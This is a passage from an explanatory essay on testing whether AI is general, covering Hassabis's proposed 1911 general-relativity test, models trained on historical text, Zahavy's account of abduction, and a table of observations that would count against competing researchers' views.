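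Finally, people should record their predictions before seeing the results. A prediction is most useful when it specifies the score, the date and which changes to the system would not count. Astra's efficient use of moves on ARC-AGI-3 was more informative because ARC Prize had guessed the opposite before launch.

### A system that stopped reading in 1911

Hassabis's proposed test of AGI has some of these features. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he suggested in New Delhi in February 2026 training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911, then seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He is looking for "true creativity", which, he explains in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), includes coming up with the right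 questions and hypotheses as well as solving conjectures. AI's recent proofs in mathematics don't meet that standard, because mathematicians had already stated the problems.

The test has a known answer and a clear prediction, but it is hard to keep the answer out of the system. Reprints of old books can include modern introductions, libraries misdate scans, and a developer who knows the answer may choose hints that lead to it. Even asking the system to reconcile gravity with special relativity does some of Einstein's work for it.

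The 1911 archive would contain more of the groundwork for general relativity. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before 1901. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, discusses a version of the test with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system has to find special relativity. That cutoff excludes Einstein's relativity papers, but special relativity needs much less mathematics.

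A harder problem is that almost nobody could pass the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system as general as a capable person had a 2% chance of finding general relativity and a patchwork of narrow skills had a 0.1% chance. Success would raise the probability that the system is general from 50% to 95%, but failure would lower it only to 49.5%. Failing the test is therefore very weak evidence against general ability, though passing would support a claim of general ability or something beyond it.

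Several researchers have nevertheless trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 to see whether it could rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity, according to 金融界's *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论，研究者训练GPT-1900尝试发现光量子等* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with the earliest cutoff at 1913, on 80 billion tokens of historical text, less than 1/500 of the amount DeepSeek used to pretrain V4.1-Flash.

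If a model that small fails to discover relativity, the most likely reason is that it isn't good enough at physics in general. Researchers could check this by training a second model of the same size on an equal amount of modern text. If the second model couldn't do undergraduate physics, they couldn't infer anything about creativity from the historical model's failure.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives the most testable account of where language models should fail. Tom Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, divides discovery into three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction proposes a new rule to explain something puzzling. He argues that general relativity needed abduction, because Einstein had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce premises. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly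 carry out the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of producing them. He thinks world models that simulate physics consistently might supply the missing ability.

An experiment could separate the two steps by giving one copy of a historical model Einstein's premises and another copy only the puzzles physicists knew about. If only the first copy succeeded, the result would fit Zahavy's account, though the second might have failed because its task was longer. If the second succeeded, the account would be wrong.

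Testers would learn more from a hundred discoveries of the sort ordinary scientists make than from one of the greatest in history. They could train models with knowledge cutoffs in different decades and ask them to explain anomalies that researchers resolved soon after each cutoff. Each model would have to give a single answer per anomaly, because otherwise it could list a thousand theories and a grader with hindsight could pick out the right one. The 虎嗅网 article similarly argues that AI can generate many hypotheses but can't tell which ones deserve years of work.

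### People are uneven too

One objection to requiring balanced ability is that people aren't balanced either. Morris and colleagues use this point to explain why a general system needn't pass every task. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the human median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the people in the sample, but most people could fail that standard. Suppose people's scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, so that a general factor explains 55% of the variance in scores, which is within the usual human range. Then only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

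Under the same assumption, the average person's weakest faculty out of ten would be at about the 14th percentile, which suggests a better threshold. A system whose weakest faculty was at or above that percentile would be no more lopsided than people are, so its profile could reasonably be called human. GPT-5 was clearly lopsided by this standard, since it could store no long-term memories.

People are also uneven in a different way from current models. Most gaps in a person's abilities come from what they haven't studied. An electrician who knows nothing about tax, for example, could learn it by taking a course. This difference is the main reason to compare learning curves. A system that was weak in many fields but could learn any of them from an ordinary textbook would be general in the way that people are. If it couldn't learn a new field, it would lack an ability that nearly everyone has,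 even if it already knew every existing one.

### When a patchwork is enough

Another objection is that enough narrow successes might amount to general ability. Morris and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that, past a certain point, the remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. Some researchers also reject a two-way split between narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

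For many purposes, a system with many narrow abilities would be enough. An employer might even prefer a system that scores 100 in eight domains and 0 in two to one that scores 80 in all ten, because it would be obvious which work to give to a person. The system that scores 80 everywhere could make a mistake anywhere, so somebody would have to check all of its work. For security, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises watching specific dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and virology. It argues that abilities will not all arrive at once, so there will be no clear moment when a system becomes general, and that a system could threaten national security even if it can't fold clothes.

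A patchwork of narrow skills falls short when unexpected tasks keep turning up. If it covers 99% of the tasks in an office, a worker who does 50 tasks a day will meet at least one uncovered task on about 40% of days. A human colleague might learn the new task in an afternoon, but the system may not be able to do it until its developers train the next version months later.

Whether a patchwork of narrow skills amounts to generality depends on how quickly and cheaply its developers can fill the gaps. If AI agents built the training environments themselves and added a skill overnight, the distinction between a patchwork and general ability would lose most of its practical importance. The process that produced the system would be general, even though the system itself would not be at any given moment. Outsiders can therefore also measure how the time and money needed to add a skill change as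 the number of skills grows.

### Observations that would count against each view

Each of these observations is more likely if the view beside it is wrong, but none is decisive by itself, and some would take years to collect.

| Observation | View it counts against | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on published tests keep rising, but scores on first contact with new domains stay flat | Scale plus refinements is enough | Gaps would be closing only where developers aimed their training |
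| After years of adding environments, each new skill still costs as much as the last | Scale plus refinements is enough | Skills that carried over would make later ones cheaper |
| Much larger models still fail when someone renames the parts of a puzzle they can solve | Scale plus refinements is enough | The models would have learned the examples without the rule |
| Agents without human data stay superhuman only inside simulators, while pretrained models keep getting broader | Silver's and Sutton's, that an agent's own experience is what matters | Human data would be doing work that experience could not replace |
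| A model learns a job in a field its developers ignored, with as much instruction as a capable newcomer needs | Sutskever's, that models generalize much worse than people | This is the ability he thinks current methods lack |
| Models that predict tokens plan movements in unfamiliar rooms as well as systems that predict summaries | LeCun's, that a different kind of prediction is needed | The world model would have come from ordinary training |
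| A model trained on text up to 1911 proposes the premises of general relativity, with no hints | Zahavy's, that language models can't make the creative jump | He expects them to manage only the deduction |
| A general model solves longer and relabeled puzzles without a hand-written planner, and its errors rise no faster than the extra steps explain | Marcus's, that networks need symbolic machinery that people supply | The network would have learned a rule that covers every case |
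| An agent that starts with no human data and no special structure learns new games as fast as a child | Lake's, that fast learning needs rich prior knowledge | The agent would have had none to draw on |
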